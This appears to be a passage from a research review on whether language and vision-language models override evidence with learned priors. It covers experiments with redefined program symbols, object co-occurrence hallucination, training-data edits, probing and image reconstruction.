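The second row is the best evidence here that the prior matters. Writing out the steps made the four models much better at running programs, including ones with unfamiliar symbols, but did not help when familiar symbols had exchanged meanings. We would expect this if the models worked through each program carefully but used the usual meaning of +. If they had simply been bad at applying rules, the extra steps should have helped in both conditions.

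Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that the error is avoidable, at least in short programs.

### How much of the failure comes from the prior

Comparing the two conditions gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy falls when models lose a helpful prior and how much further it falls when they have a misleading one. Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in two notations, one of which breaks each operation into smaller steps. Averaged over both notations and all seven reasoning models, accuracy on short programs was 92.7% with ordinary symbols, 76.4% with new symbols and 40.5% with exchanged meanings. By this estimate, losing the helpful prior lowered accuracy by about 16 points, and the misleading prior lowered it by another 36, about two-thirds of the total loss from exchanging the meanings.

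The true share could well be higher, because the condition with new symbols was probably harder in ways unrelated to priors. The new symbols replaced keywords such as "while" as well as the operators, and models needed more tokens to represent them. A more direct way to measure the bias rate would be to run every program with the ordinary meanings and count how many of a model's wrong answers match the result.

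The effect of the prior also depends on how the prompt presents the rules. With exchanged meanings, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 71% in one notation and 7% in the other, although it scored above 80% with new symbols in both. It was the same model with the same expectations about + and −. In terms of the odds rule, the rules apparently had much less weight in one notation than in the other. (o3-mini did better in the notation that QwQ handled badly, so neither is better for every model.)

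Weak rule-following matters much more in long programs. The researchers tested the three best models on randomly generated programs with a median length of 794 lines. The table below averages the models' results over both notations.

| | Short programs | Long programs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with ordinary symbols | 99.0% | 45.8% |
| Points lost with new symbols | 6.5 | 21.5 |
| Further points lost with exchanged meanings | 20.7 | 8.3 |

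Accuracy fell by more than half before any symbols were changed. New symbols then lowered it more than the conflict with the prior did. The measured drop from the conflict is probably too small, because QwQ's accuracy with new symbols was already close to zero and could not fall much further.

Other results also point to weak rule-following. When Qwen2.5 32B answered directly, adding the ordinary rules, which only restate what the symbols normally mean, cut its accuracy on short programs from 50% to 29%. In another task, models had to write out every rule they applied and every intermediate state, and only four models ever succeeded. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 32% with ordinary symbols in the finer notation and 35% in both altered conditions. Failures were just as common when the symbols had their usual meanings, so a prior about symbols can't explain them.

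### When new symbols do more damage

A follow-up study found the opposite order even on short programs. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked open-weight models whether a program would run or stop with an error and, if it stopped, which rule it broke. The median loss on short programs was 19 points with exchanged meanings and 32 points with new symbols. Every new symbol was a single token this time, so unusually long token sequences can't explain the larger loss with new symbols.

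The task explains much of the apparent conflict with the earlier result. For each working program, the researchers made five faulty versions: a "break" outside a loop, a "continue" outside a loop, a division by zero, a remainder after division by zero, and a variable used before its declaration. Swapping the operators directly changes only the division by zero, which now looks like a harmless multiplication. These programs make up a sixth of the total, so a model that ignored the new meanings but was otherwise perfect would miss them all and lose only about 17 points.

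The three best models lost 18 to 27 points, close to that figure. Marinov and colleagues found that accuracy on division by zero dropped when the meanings changed. They also found that two of these models' most common mistake on short programs was accepting faulty ones as valid. The new symbols, by contrast, replaced the signs or keywords involved in four of the five errors. Weak rule-following therefore had many more chances to show up in the study than the prior did.

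Models differ in whether their errors come mainly from learned expectations or from trouble applying the rules. With one of the two notations, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored 99% with ordinary symbols, 98% with new ones and 77% with exchanged meanings. It could follow rules for symbols it had no expectations about, so its 22-point loss is hard to explain by anything but the prior. Ministral 3 14B, answering directly, scored 90%, 32% and 75% in the same three conditions. Its main problem was applying the rules at all, and familiar symbols helped it even when most operators had exchanged meanings.

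Familiar algorithms can create the same conflict without any redefined symbols. Citing earlier research, Marinov and colleagues write that when someone slightly changes the loop bounds in a standard sorting program, models often predict the fully sorted list instead of tracing what the altered code does. This is closer to everyday programming than swapping + and −, because a bug in a well-known routine is a small departure from a familiar pattern. A model that predicts the usual result could easily overlook the bug.

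## The view that training frequencies cause the errors

At its strongest, this view holds that the more often two things appeared together in training, the more likely a model is to report one when only the other is present. *Causal-LLaVA* (2025) proposes that training gives overlapping internal representations to objects that often appear together, so that seeing one raises the probability of the other and the model may disregard what the picture shows. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) also proposes that models learn a bias toward frequent pairs and misjudge objects because of it.

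The odds rule makes the view more precise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of every 100 training pictures with a remote control also contain a television. A model that learned exactly this frequency would start with odds of 9 to 1 for a television, and would report one unless the picture favored its absence by more than 9 to 1. If 99 of every 100 contained a television, that threshold would rise to 99 to 1. Errors should therefore increase with co-occurrence. They should also change if the co-occurrences in the training data are edited while the test stays the same, but this is much harder to check.

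### Errors that follow frequency in pictures

Most of the evidence from images is correlational. POPE's hardest questions, for example, are about absent objects that usually accompany the ones shown. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) scores each caption by adding up how strongly its hallucinated objects co-occur with others. Captions with hallucinations tended to score higher. But because the score is a sum, longer captions may score higher anyway, and they have more room for mistakes.

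*Understanding and Evaluating Hallucinations in 3D Visual Language Models* (2025) finds a similar pattern in models that receive three-dimensional scans of rooms. The objects these models hallucinated most, such as floors, walls and doors, were also the most likely to be present when another object was. However, nearly every room has a floor, so a floor is likely whatever else is there. This result could reflect how common an object is on its own rather than which objects it appears with.

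In 2024, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, extended the idea from objects to relationships. They considered three kinds of co-occurrence:

- two relationships, since a man who swings a bat is often also standing in dirt
- a subject and a relationship, since a chef is usually cooking
- a relationship and an object, since people with bikes are usually riding them

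For one example of each kind, they ranked relationships by co-occurrence and plotted how often LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated them. The model generally hallucinated the more frequent relationships more often. In a separate example, it was given a picture of a cat in a soccer uniform with a ball. It wrongly agreed that a "soccer player" was kicking the ball, but answered correctly when the question said "cat". Since the picture was the same both times, the words "soccer player" seem to have triggered the expectation.

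Wu and colleagues also collected about 20 unusual images from the web, including a motorcycle with one wheel that a model said had two. The best model got half of the counterfactual questions right, but the correct answer to these questions was always "no". LLaVA-1.5 had answered "yes" to 76% of the main benchmark's questions, although the correct answer to half of them was "no". Its tendency to answer "yes" can therefore explain some of its failures on the unusual images without reference to training frequencies.

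Weak perception could produce all of these correlations too, just as it can produce a high bias rate. Weak perception would then cause the mistake, and co-occurrence would predict which object the model names.

### Facts that models have seen often

Text allows better measurements because some developers publish their training data, so researchers can count what is in it. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as "Miles Davis" and "trumpet", appeared together in the training data for three models in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They approximated a model's step from musician to instrument with a linear formula, and tested the formula by using it to edit the model's representation of Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar".

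Across 25 kinds of fact, the success of such edits correlated more strongly with average co-occurrence (r = 0.82) than with how often the first half of the fact appeared on its own (0.66) or the second half did (0.59). The edits worked almost every time once average co-occurrence passed about 1,000 to 4,000, depending on the model. So how a model stores a fact is related to how often the two halves appear together, not just to how often each one appears. But nothing in these prompts contradicted the facts.

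In 2023, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick tested models on prompts that contradicted a known fact, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They reported that models gave the memorized answer, Warsaw, more often when the country appeared more frequently in training data, and also when the false capital did.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the test on 31 models, with 47,299 prompts about 218 countries. They estimated each country's frequency from how common its name is in a general collection of text. This measures familiarity with the country, not how often pairs such as "Poland" and "Warsaw" appear together. They counted a model as supporting the original finding if the rank correlation between frequency and memorized answers was at least 0.3 and the most common tenth of countries produced at least 5 points more memorized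 answers than the rarest tenth.

Of the 31 models, 17 met both conditions. The table shows how often five of the models gave the memorized answer.

| Model | Rarest tenth of countries | Most common tenth | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 10.9% | 74.5% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0% | 65.9% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25.3% | 24.0% | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 9.3% | 0.07 |

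A model that never learned a rare country's capital can't recall it, which may explain some of Pythia-12B's low score on the rarest countries. But this doesn't explain the whole trend. Models of this size gave at least 85% of the capitals correctly when the prompt contained no contradiction, yet Pythia-12B's reliance on memory kept rising well into the more common half of the list.

Fouilhé and colleagues suggest two explanations for the exceptions. Models trained on far more data may store even rare facts firmly, so frequency no longer makes a difference. Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia. Alternatively, the frequency estimates may not match Qwen3's training data, which is not public.

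The results for the smaller Qwen3-Base models count against the second reading. The same estimates gave correlations of 0.58 to 0.72 for the four versions from 0.6B to 8B, and the correlation vanished only at 14B. Poor estimates should have failed for the small versions too. The first reading is also incomplete, since all of these versions reportedly had the same amount of data. Size must matter as well, perhaps because a larger model can store more rare facts.

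Qwen3-14B is a weak exception because it almost never gave the memorized answer to this prompt, so any effect of frequency would have been hard to detect. Qwen3-Base-14B, the version without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, is a better exception. It gave the memorized answer to between 21% and 32% of the prompts in every frequency group.

The wording of the question mattered far more than frequency in some models. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the question about each country with an opening such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the share of cases in which Qwen3-14B favored the memorized answer rose from 0% to 95%. In the Pythia models, stating the false capital twice raised the share of answers that followed the prompt to between 85% and 97%. The training data was the same in each comparison, so training frequency alone cannot determine whether a model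 favors the memorized answer or follows the prompt.

### Editing the training data

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested for a causal effect by changing the training data and training again. They used OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developers publish the data and saved versions from during training. The procedure for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" had four steps:

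1. Find facts that the model first answered correctly at a particular saved version and continued to answer correctly later.
2. Search the training data just before that point for documents that mention both "Paris" and "France".
3. Replace those documents with unrelated ones.
4. Go back to the previous saved version, train on the edited data, and ask about the facts again.

They ran each condition five times because training on identical data gave slightly different results each time. They also retrained on the original data for comparison and, as a control, tracked all the facts they had not targeted.

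Removing the co-occurrences lowered accuracy on the targeted facts in both model sizes but hardly changed accuracy on the control facts. Moving documents with co-occurrences earlier in training led the models to learn more of the facts early. These results are good evidence that co-occurrence helps a model learn an association.

Co-occurrence is far from the only cause. After Nadkarni and colleagues removed the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, accuracy was still 30.7 to 66.5 points above a baseline that always picks the most common answer for that type of fact. They suggest that the models may have drawn on earlier data or on connections across several documents. To suppress learning completely, they had to remove every document that mentioned either half, which meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents, compared with 0.5% to 4.7% when they removed only co-occurrences.

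These were factual questions, with no conflicting evidence to override. A second experiment came closer to testing whether expectations override the input. It used sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", and asked whom the pronoun refers to. The meaning of the sentence suggests the developer. The researchers selected sentence pairs that a model got right when the pronoun fit the stereotype for that profession and wrong when it did not.

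They then edited the training documents that mentioned these professions, changing the stereotypical pronouns to the other gender. After retraining, the gap in accuracy between stereotypical and non-stereotypical sentences narrowed in both model sizes, both for professions associated with men and for those associated with women.

Here the input supports one answer, a learned association favors another, and editing the training data reduces the association's effect. But the accuracy gap between stereotypical and non-stereotypical sentences can narrow because a model gets more of the non-stereotypical ones right or because it gets fewer of the stereotypical ones right. Only the first would mean the model was following the sentence more closely. The models were also very early in training and may not have been good at working out what pronouns refer to.

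### The dose experiment

If exposure causes the preference, more exposure should strengthen it. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested this with invented people, whom the models could not have learned about before. Their motivating example is the question of which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records and was not associated with the All-Stars. The second clue rules out Clapton, but a model chose him anyway, perhaps because it associates him more strongly with the record label.

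One experiment used 50 pairs of invented people, with 40 training sentences about each person. The dose set how much more often one person in each pair appeared with institution B and the other with institution F. At a dose of 0, each person appeared with each institution in 2 sentences. At a dose of 1, each person appeared with one institution in 28 sentences and with the other in 2. The rest of each person's 40 sentences were neutral.

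In the test, the prompt contained short biographies of both people and a question that only one of them fit. Both biographies mentioned the same institution, either B or F, so the institution didn't help identify the right person. The person linked to F in training was always the right answer. If training exposure mattered, mentioning B should push a model toward the wrong person.

Tong and colleagues measured how much more probable the wrong name was than the right one, using the average log-probability per token. They subtracted the result for F from the result for B. A model that ignored the institution would score 0. The table shows the average of three training runs for each model.

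| Model | Dose 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.131 | 0.200 | 0.232 | 0.221 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.285 | 0.564 | 0.531 |

The slope, which is the estimated change from a dose of 0 to a dose of 1, was positive in all nine runs. The researchers started from the same saved model at every dose and kept the people, questions and number of sentences constant, so the trend is hard to attribute to anything but exposure.

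The size of the effect varies about tenfold between models. Ministral, the most affected, scored 0.564, which means that switching from F to B multiplied the odds of the wrong name by about 1.8 per token, or about 17 for a name of five tokens. If Ministral had judged the two people purely by how often each had appeared with the institution, it would have favored the right person by 14 to 1 under F and the wrong person by 14 to 1 under B, so switching would have multiplied the odds by 196. Even Ministral therefore fell well short of copying its training frequencies, although the researchers retrained only its last few layers, and only briefly.

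### From a changed preference to a wrong answer

The dose experiment measured a shift in preference, but not how many answers changed from right to wrong. Even with that shift, the right person could have remained the preferred answer on every question.

Tong and colleagues connected associations to wrong answers in a separate test, with questions about real scientists. They took 91 questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered incorrectly, each with one phrase that favored the wrong scientist and another that favored the right one. Blanking out the first phrase raised the share of right answers from 37.9% to 52.4%, while blanking out a random phrase of the same length left it at 38.0%. Blanking out the phrase that favored the right scientist lowered it to 15.4%. These phrases affected the answers, but nobody had varied how often the model saw them in training. The other experiment linked exposure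 only to preference, so neither shows the whole path from training exposure to errors.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) come closest to covering this view in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. They trained language models from scratch on pairs of statements that share most of their words, much like "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". One statement in each pair was 2 to 100 times as common as the other. In the greeting example, the error would be to continue "Happy Groundhog" with "Year", the ending of the more common statement, even though the prompt contains the word that determines the answer.

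Their measure divides how often this error occurs by how often the model completes the common statement correctly. They found that it follows a simple formula:

relative error rate = α × log(*P* / *P*₀)

*P* is the ratio of common to rare statements, and α and *P*₀ are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of the ratio adds the same amount to the error rate, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 raises it as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1. This pattern must eventually stop because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The odds rule similarly predicts that the log-odds of the error increase with the logarithm of the ratio.

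This experiment shows that exposure can cause wrong answers even when the prompt contains the deciding token. But a model may have erred because it had not learned well enough what that token implied, which is closer to ignorance than to overriding known evidence. The training statements consisted of randomly chosen tokens, so the model could learn the implication only from the rare statements themselves.

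The researchers' second set of experiments partly answers this objection. They gave existing models further training on tasks in ordinary language, such as working out which of two events came first, or ending the proverb "Actions speak louder than" with "thoughts" when told to. The formula from the artificial data predicted the error rates with an average relative error of 8%. These models had already learned what "before", "after" and "thoughts" mean. But training on many near-identical examples with the same answer can also lead a model to answer without using the whole question, which is different from relying on a well-known fact.

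To show that training exposure makes a model contradict plain evidence, an experiment would need to vary the exposure, confirm separately that the model can read the evidence, and then count the answers that follow the model's learned expectations instead of the evidence. VLind-Bench includes the second and third steps for images, but does not vary the models' training.

### Retraining with different pictures

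The direct test for images is to change which objects appear together in the training data and train again. Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, did a version of this with two of the small captioning networks that preceded today's vision-language models. They swapped objects in the training captions, so a caption about a person playing with a dog might have a fork in place of the person. Their most thorough method kept a running count of object pairs so that all pairs gradually became about equally frequent.

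The method also required giving the networks a list of the objects in each picture so that the researchers could change the list to match the caption. The table shows the share of captions that mentioned an absent object.

| Network | Original | With object lists | With object lists and evened-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 10.1% | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| AoA | 9.1% | 7.1% | 6.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the lists. Evening out the pairs reduced errors by a further 0.5 to 0.9 points, in the direction the frequency view predicts. This small gain is hard to interpret because Biten and colleagues also removed adjectives from the altered captions. When they left the adjectives in, UpDown's error rate with evened-out pairs was 6.5%, no better than with the lists alone.

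Another problem is that the researchers changed the captions and lists but not the pictures. A network trained on a picture of a dog with the word "fork" in both the list and the caption learns to rely on the list. They checked this by withholding the lists during the test. Given only the picture, UpDown mentioned absent objects in 9.8% of its captions after training on evened-out pairs, compared with 9.2% without that training. Changing the co-occurrences had not made the network better at reporting what was in the picture.

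*HalluciDoctor* (2023) applies a similar idea to the data used to train a vision-language model. It first removes false descriptions from the dataset, then adds examples in which an object appears in a scene where it is plausible but rarely found. Comparing the resulting dataset with the original would therefore mix the effects of both changes. A cleaner test would use accurate descriptions in both datasets and vary only which objects appear together, using real pictures of remote controls with and without televisions.

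## Whether the evidence is lost or present and unused

Training frequencies can explain why a model expects a peacock to have two legs, but not why it still answers "2" when shown a picture of a three-legged one. One explanation is that the image encoder loses the information about the third leg. A rival explanation is that the language model receives that information but doesn't use it. A better encoder would fix the first problem but might not help with the second.

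### The case that the encoder loses the detail

The image encoder is usually CLIP or a close relative, trained to match pictures with their captions. Captions often omit details such as which way a dog is facing, so an encoder can match them well without recording those details. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Shengbang Tong and colleagues collected "CLIP-blind pairs", pictures that look clearly different to a person but that CLIP turns into nearly identical vectors. Because the difference is almost gone from the encoder's output, the language model has little except its expectations to rely on, and vision-language models often answered questions about these differences incorrectly.

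Other tests from 2024 used simple geometric tasks, such as judging whether two circles overlap or counting how many times two lines cross. Models often failed these too, and a strong prior is unlikely to be the cause, since circles have no usual arrangement. But these failures don't settle whether the information was lost or went unused, because the encoder may have recorded the overlap and the language model may have failed to use it.

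Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, tested the related claim that expectations take over as the evidence fades. They recolored objects in photographs, such as making a banana purple, and then drained the color from the whole picture in six steps. Six models had to name the color of "the banana" or of "the object" inside a box. Only the first question names something with a usual color, so the difference between the two measures the effect of the prior. Before any color was drained, naming the object made the models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the color shown. In five of the six models, that drop grew from 6–12% of the score on the "object" question to 10–36% by the fourth step.

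The result is in the direction the odds rule predicts, but it supports the rule less than it seems to. In absolute terms, the pull stayed between 2 and 9 points at the intermediate steps, so it grew only relative to the score, which was falling. Xie and Alanwar also removed the evidence from the picture, so their experiment shows what happens when evidence is missing. We can learn little from it about whether an encoder loses evidence from a clear picture. On the clear pictures, the models reported the odd color 64% to 79% of the time.

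### The case that the evidence arrives and goes unused

In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Jiaang Li and colleagues accept that encoders discard small objects and precise textures, but dispute that this explains errors about coarse features such as color or the number of legs. In their view, the evidence about coarse features is present in the language model, which has no consistent policy for when to follow or override it.

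One paper first argues that the visual signal can't be too weak to matter, because a model reported a watermelon's red rind even when told to ignore the picture. This shows that some visual evidence affects the model's answer. But a rind fills much more of a picture than a detail such as a third leg, so evidence of the smaller detail could still be lost.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) compares a model's internal states for pairs such as a blue banana and a yellow one. If poor encoding caused the errors, the two states should differ less in the cases the model gets wrong. The size of the difference barely predicted which cases those were. Across 3,451 cases, it had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.528, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. However, two states can differ for reasons unrelated to the banana's color, so this is a crude measure of whether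 the internal state contains the right answer.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports a second result of this kind, using classifiers trained on the encoders of six models to tell altered pictures from unaltered ones. The classifiers' accuracy was 66 to 71 percentage points higher than the rate at which the models' answers changed. The comparison is lopsided, though, because guessing between two equally common kinds of picture is right half the time, and an answer needs to change only if the alteration affects what the question is about.

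*NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that LLaVA-1.5's encoder detected objects with 83% accuracy on questions the full model got wrong. However, the precision and recall it reports imply that always answering "yes" would have scored about 82%.

Three other methods test more directly whether the evidence is lost or present and unused. Researchers have used a probe to read the answer out of a model, reconstructed the picture from the model's internal state, and put worked examples in the prompt to see whether the model then gives the right answer.

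### Probing for a masked dog

Yifan Li and colleagues (a different group) built POPEv2 from 500 photographs in the MSCOCO training set, which many developers use to train vision-language models. They covered one object in each photograph with a black rectangle. The objects took up 5% to 25% of the picture, and people checked that no part of the covered object was visible. The researchers then asked models whether the object was in the image, once with the original and once with the masked version.

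LLaVA-1.5-7B confirmed 95.4% of the visible objects but denied only 49.0% of the masked ones. Nine of the eleven models denied fewer than 70%.

To find out what LLaVA-1.5-7B had registered, the researchers trained linear probes:

1. They gave the model 7,000 ordinary photographs, half of them with a dog, and the question "Is there a dog in the image?"
2. They recorded its internal vectors at the encoder, after the projector, and at the first, middle and last layers of the language model.
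3. At each point they averaged the vectors and trained a probe to tell from the average whether the photograph contained a dog.
4. They tested the probes on 177 other photographs in which they had masked the dog.

Inside the language model, the accuracy of probes on the image vectors fell with depth, from 100% to 94.92% (168 of 177 pictures) at the last probe. The model's own answers were 80.79% accurate (143 of 177).

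That gap of 25 pictures is weaker evidence than it seems, because every test photograph had its dog masked, so the right answer was always "no". A probe that never detected a dog would have scored 100%. Training on an even mix of photographs makes such an extreme bias unlikely, but the training pictures had no black rectangles, and the probe may simply default to "no dog" when a picture contains one. LLaVA, by contrast, is biased toward "yes", which it answered to 73% of the POPEv2 questions. The probe and LLaVA may therefore have much the same information but different thresholds for answering "yes". A fairer test would mix visible and masked dogs.

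A second difficulty is that the black rectangle hides the dog without showing that no dog is there. A person who saw a leash running up to a black rectangle would probably guess that a dog was behind it. Answering "yes" is still wrong if the question is about what the image shows, but some of these errors may be sensible inferences from context.

POPEv2 also contains evidence that better vision can help. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which divides each picture into a grid and processes it at higher resolution, said that 66.2% of the masked objects were absent, against 49.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. A larger language model helped much less, and in the Qwen2-VL family the smallest model did best. Yifan Li and colleagues conclude that perception matters more than size here. This is in slight tension with their main claim that the fault lies at the output end of the model, although clearer visual evidence could in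 principle overcome a bias introduced later.

### The case against the language model head

They argue that the language model head must introduce the error, because it turns the hidden states into the output, and the hidden states contain the right answer while the output does not. They also cite the high logits for "TV" and "laptop" in the remote-control caption.

Neither point settles the matter. When the head produces an answer, it reads only the vector at the last position, whereas the probes read an average over many positions. Information about the dog could be present at the image positions but never reach the last position, where the head could use it. The logits would show a preference for "TV" wherever in the model it arose, because every preference must pass through the head to affect the output.

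A better test is the unlearning method that the researchers call Obliviate, because it changes nothing except the head:

1. The model writes new captions for pictures from its own training data.
2. A comparison with the original captions picks out the phrases that mention absent objects.
3. Further training makes those phrases less probable. It also makes correct answers more probable, so that the model does not lose its general abilities.
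4. Only the weights of the head change, which is about 2% of the model.

The table shows the effect on POPEv2 for three models. The figures for visible objects after unlearning follow from the published scores.

| Model | Visible objects confirmed | Masked objects denied |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% → 82.0% | 49.0% → 84.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6% → 85.0% | 64.2% → 90.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4% → 92.2% | 94.2% → 91.6% |

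The first two models gained more on masked objects than they lost on visible ones, so their overall accuracy rose. But much of the change was a shift from "yes" to "no". The smallest model, which had slightly favored "no", shifted the other way. Obliviate therefore seems to work largely by correcting a general bias toward one answer, which is different from a learned link between, say, leashes and dogs.

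Captions are more informative because they involve no yes-or-no question. Retraining one layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B cut the share of its captions that mentioned an absent object from 46.7% to 34.7%. In Qwen2-VL-72B the share barely changed, from 15.4% to 15.2%.

The researchers also compared places to intervene. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, training the head alone raised the F1 score on POPEv2 from 81.91 to 83.38, while training the whole model lowered it to 80.44. The head is evidently a convenient place to apply a correction. Whether the error starts there is another matter. (Turning the dial on a kitchen scale can cancel out the weight of the bowl, but nobody would conclude that the dial was faulty.)

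### Redrawing the picture from the last layer

A probe tests only for information that a researcher has chosen in advance. Jiaang Li and colleagues instead tried to reconstruct the whole image from a model's last-layer representations, using the pictures of altered animals from VLMBias.

1. A model whose weights stay fixed processes a picture of, for example, a five-legged horse.
2. The researchers keep only the last-layer vectors at the 256 image positions.
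3. A small trainable network translates those vectors into input for an image generator, which draws a picture.
4. Two people look at the drawing and report the animal, its color and the number of legs.

The small network and the generator were trained only on ordinary photographs, so any expectations they learned about legs favored the usual number. An extra leg in a drawing therefore almost certainly came from the model's vectors.

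The altered leg count appeared in 93.4% of the drawings from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and in 97.8% of those from Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B. Yet all three models almost always gave the wrong number when asked about the same pictures. The drawings also resembled the altered pictures more than the ordinary ones on all four measures of similarity, though they reproduced fine textures poorly. In smaller tests with 50 pictures each, people could recover altered colors, sizes and weights from 92–98% of the drawings.

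Even if the answer does not depend on these vectors, because no later layer reads them, the model computes them from vectors in earlier layers. If they contain information about the leg, the earlier vectors did too. For these animals and these models, the experiment comes close to ruling out the idea that the encoder lost the leg.

The drawings do not show that the models represented the number of legs. Vectors that record a picture patch by patch would be enough to redraw it, even if nothing in the model represented "five", just as a photograph on a hard disk contains the legs without a count of them. Two people counted the legs in the drawings, and counting may be the step at which the models failed.

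### Following or ignoring the image on request

To study separately whether models use the evidence they have, the same researchers built WhatIfVis, a benchmark of 3,049 examples about settings, colors, counts, sizes and weights. In one picture, a desert surrounds the Eiffel Tower. A model gets the question "What is the Eiffel Tower surrounded by?" twice, once with an instruction to consider only the image and once with an instruction to ignore it. It passes if it gives "desert" a higher probability than "cityscape" under the first instruction and a lower one under the second. Each example also has a version that replaces the picture with a sentence, such as a statement that the tower is in a desert.

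Six models passed 14.7% of the examples with pictures and 43.4% of those with sentences. Choosing at random would pass 25%, so the score with pictures means that models often kept the same preference regardless of the instruction.

The two halves of the test came out very differently:

| | Picture | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the evidence when told to | 68.9% | 69.5% |
| Followed the evidence when told to | 45.7% | 73.9% |

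Jiaang Li and colleagues read the second row as a failure to use the image, but poor vision would produce the same result. A sentence that states the number of legs gives the model the answer, which it would have to find for itself in a picture. For this reason, the researchers treat the results with sentences as an upper bound. The variation across topics also suggests that vision is part of the problem. The gap was moderate for colors, where models passed 32.8% of the examples with pictures and 49.1% with sentences, but much larger for counts, at 2.8% and 60.4%. If models can set aside what they know about horses when a sentence gives the number of legs, then much of their trouble with pictures comes before any choice between evidence and memory. In an appendix, the researchers largely concede this and attribute the differences between topics to visual access to the evidence.

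The researchers then looked for an internal switch between the two ways of answering. They fine-tuned the models to obey the instructions, used activation patching to find the layers that settle the choice, and learned a single direction *u* in the model's internal state there. They applied it to the original models, with no instruction in the prompt, by fixing how far the state extends in that direction:

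new state = old state − (*u* · old state) *u* + *c* *u*

Here *u* has length 1, and *c* is one of two constants, one for following the image and one for ignoring it. Only the component along *u* changes. This *steering vector* raised the pass rate from 14.7% to 37.7%, while a random direction lowered it to 5.9%.

So a change along one direction inside an unmodified model can often decide whether its answer follows the picture, which would be hard to explain if information from the picture had never reached that point. But the models improved mostly at telling the two modes apart. The share of cases in which they followed the image when they should rose only from 45.7% to 54.7%, where chance is 50%. Fine-tuning, which changed weights throughout the models, raised it to 62.5%, compared with 93.3% for sentences. The fine-tuning examples covered only one of the five topics, and wider training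 might do better. Still, the share would probably have risen further if more than nine-tenths of the altered evidence were present in a usable form.

### Worked examples in the prompt

In-context demonstrations test more directly whether a model can use the evidence, because the model itself has to produce the right answer with its weights unchanged. Wang and colleagues put up to 32 worked examples before each question. For a question about a peacock's legs, the examples might include a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot, each with the correct number of legs. Sixteen examples are unlikely to teach a model to see or count, but they may be enough to get it to count instead of recalling the usual answer.

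With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones, averaged over questions about leg counts, colors, sign shapes, directions and spatial relations. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, scores should have risen on both kinds of picture.

A prompt full of unusual animals is a reason to expect another, so the examples may have lowered the prior odds against an unusual animal without changing how the model uses the picture. In the peacock example, the odds rule gave three legs a probability of only 9% after evidence of 100 to 1. If the prompt had made the two counts equally likely beforehand, the same evidence would have raised that probability to 99%. The gain therefore doesn't prove that the model had been giving the picture too little weight.

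The gain does show that the model had some evidence to weigh. If the likelihood ratio had been 1, meaning the evidence favored neither kind of picture, a changed expectation could only have traded errors on one kind for errors on the other. A control experiment also limits how much of the gain a changed expectation can explain. Examples of counting abstract shapes, which gave no hint that the animals might have unusual legs, raised Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy on leg counts from 32.1% to 43.5%, about half of the full gain. Replacing the example images with blank pictures lowered accuracy from 32.1% to 28.4%, so a longer prompt alone did not help.

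Wang and colleagues then found a way to improve the answers without any examples. They matched the model's image vectors to the nearest words and blocked the vectors that matched words for the animal, such as "peacock", so the model could not use them to answer. As a control, they blocked the same number of other image vectors at random. The table shows leg-counting accuracy for ordinary and altered animals combined.

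| | Qwen3-VL 32B | Gemma-4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 32.1% | 40.9% |
| Random vectors blocked | 28.2% | 36.5% |
| Vectors for the animal blocked | 46.3% | 58.8% |
| 16 worked examples | 54.4% | 73.9% |

Blocking removes information and adds none about legs, yet accuracy rose by 14 and 18 points. The only way I know to reconcile this with the view that the expectation merely fills a gap is that a model that no longer recognizes the animal might guess. The published figures imply that Qwen3-VL 32B went from about 3% to about 32% on altered animals alone, and guessing among the five possible counts would give about 20%. Gemma-4 31B's results are harder to explain by guessing, because with worked examples its accuracy on altered animals rose from 21.3% to 70.1%.

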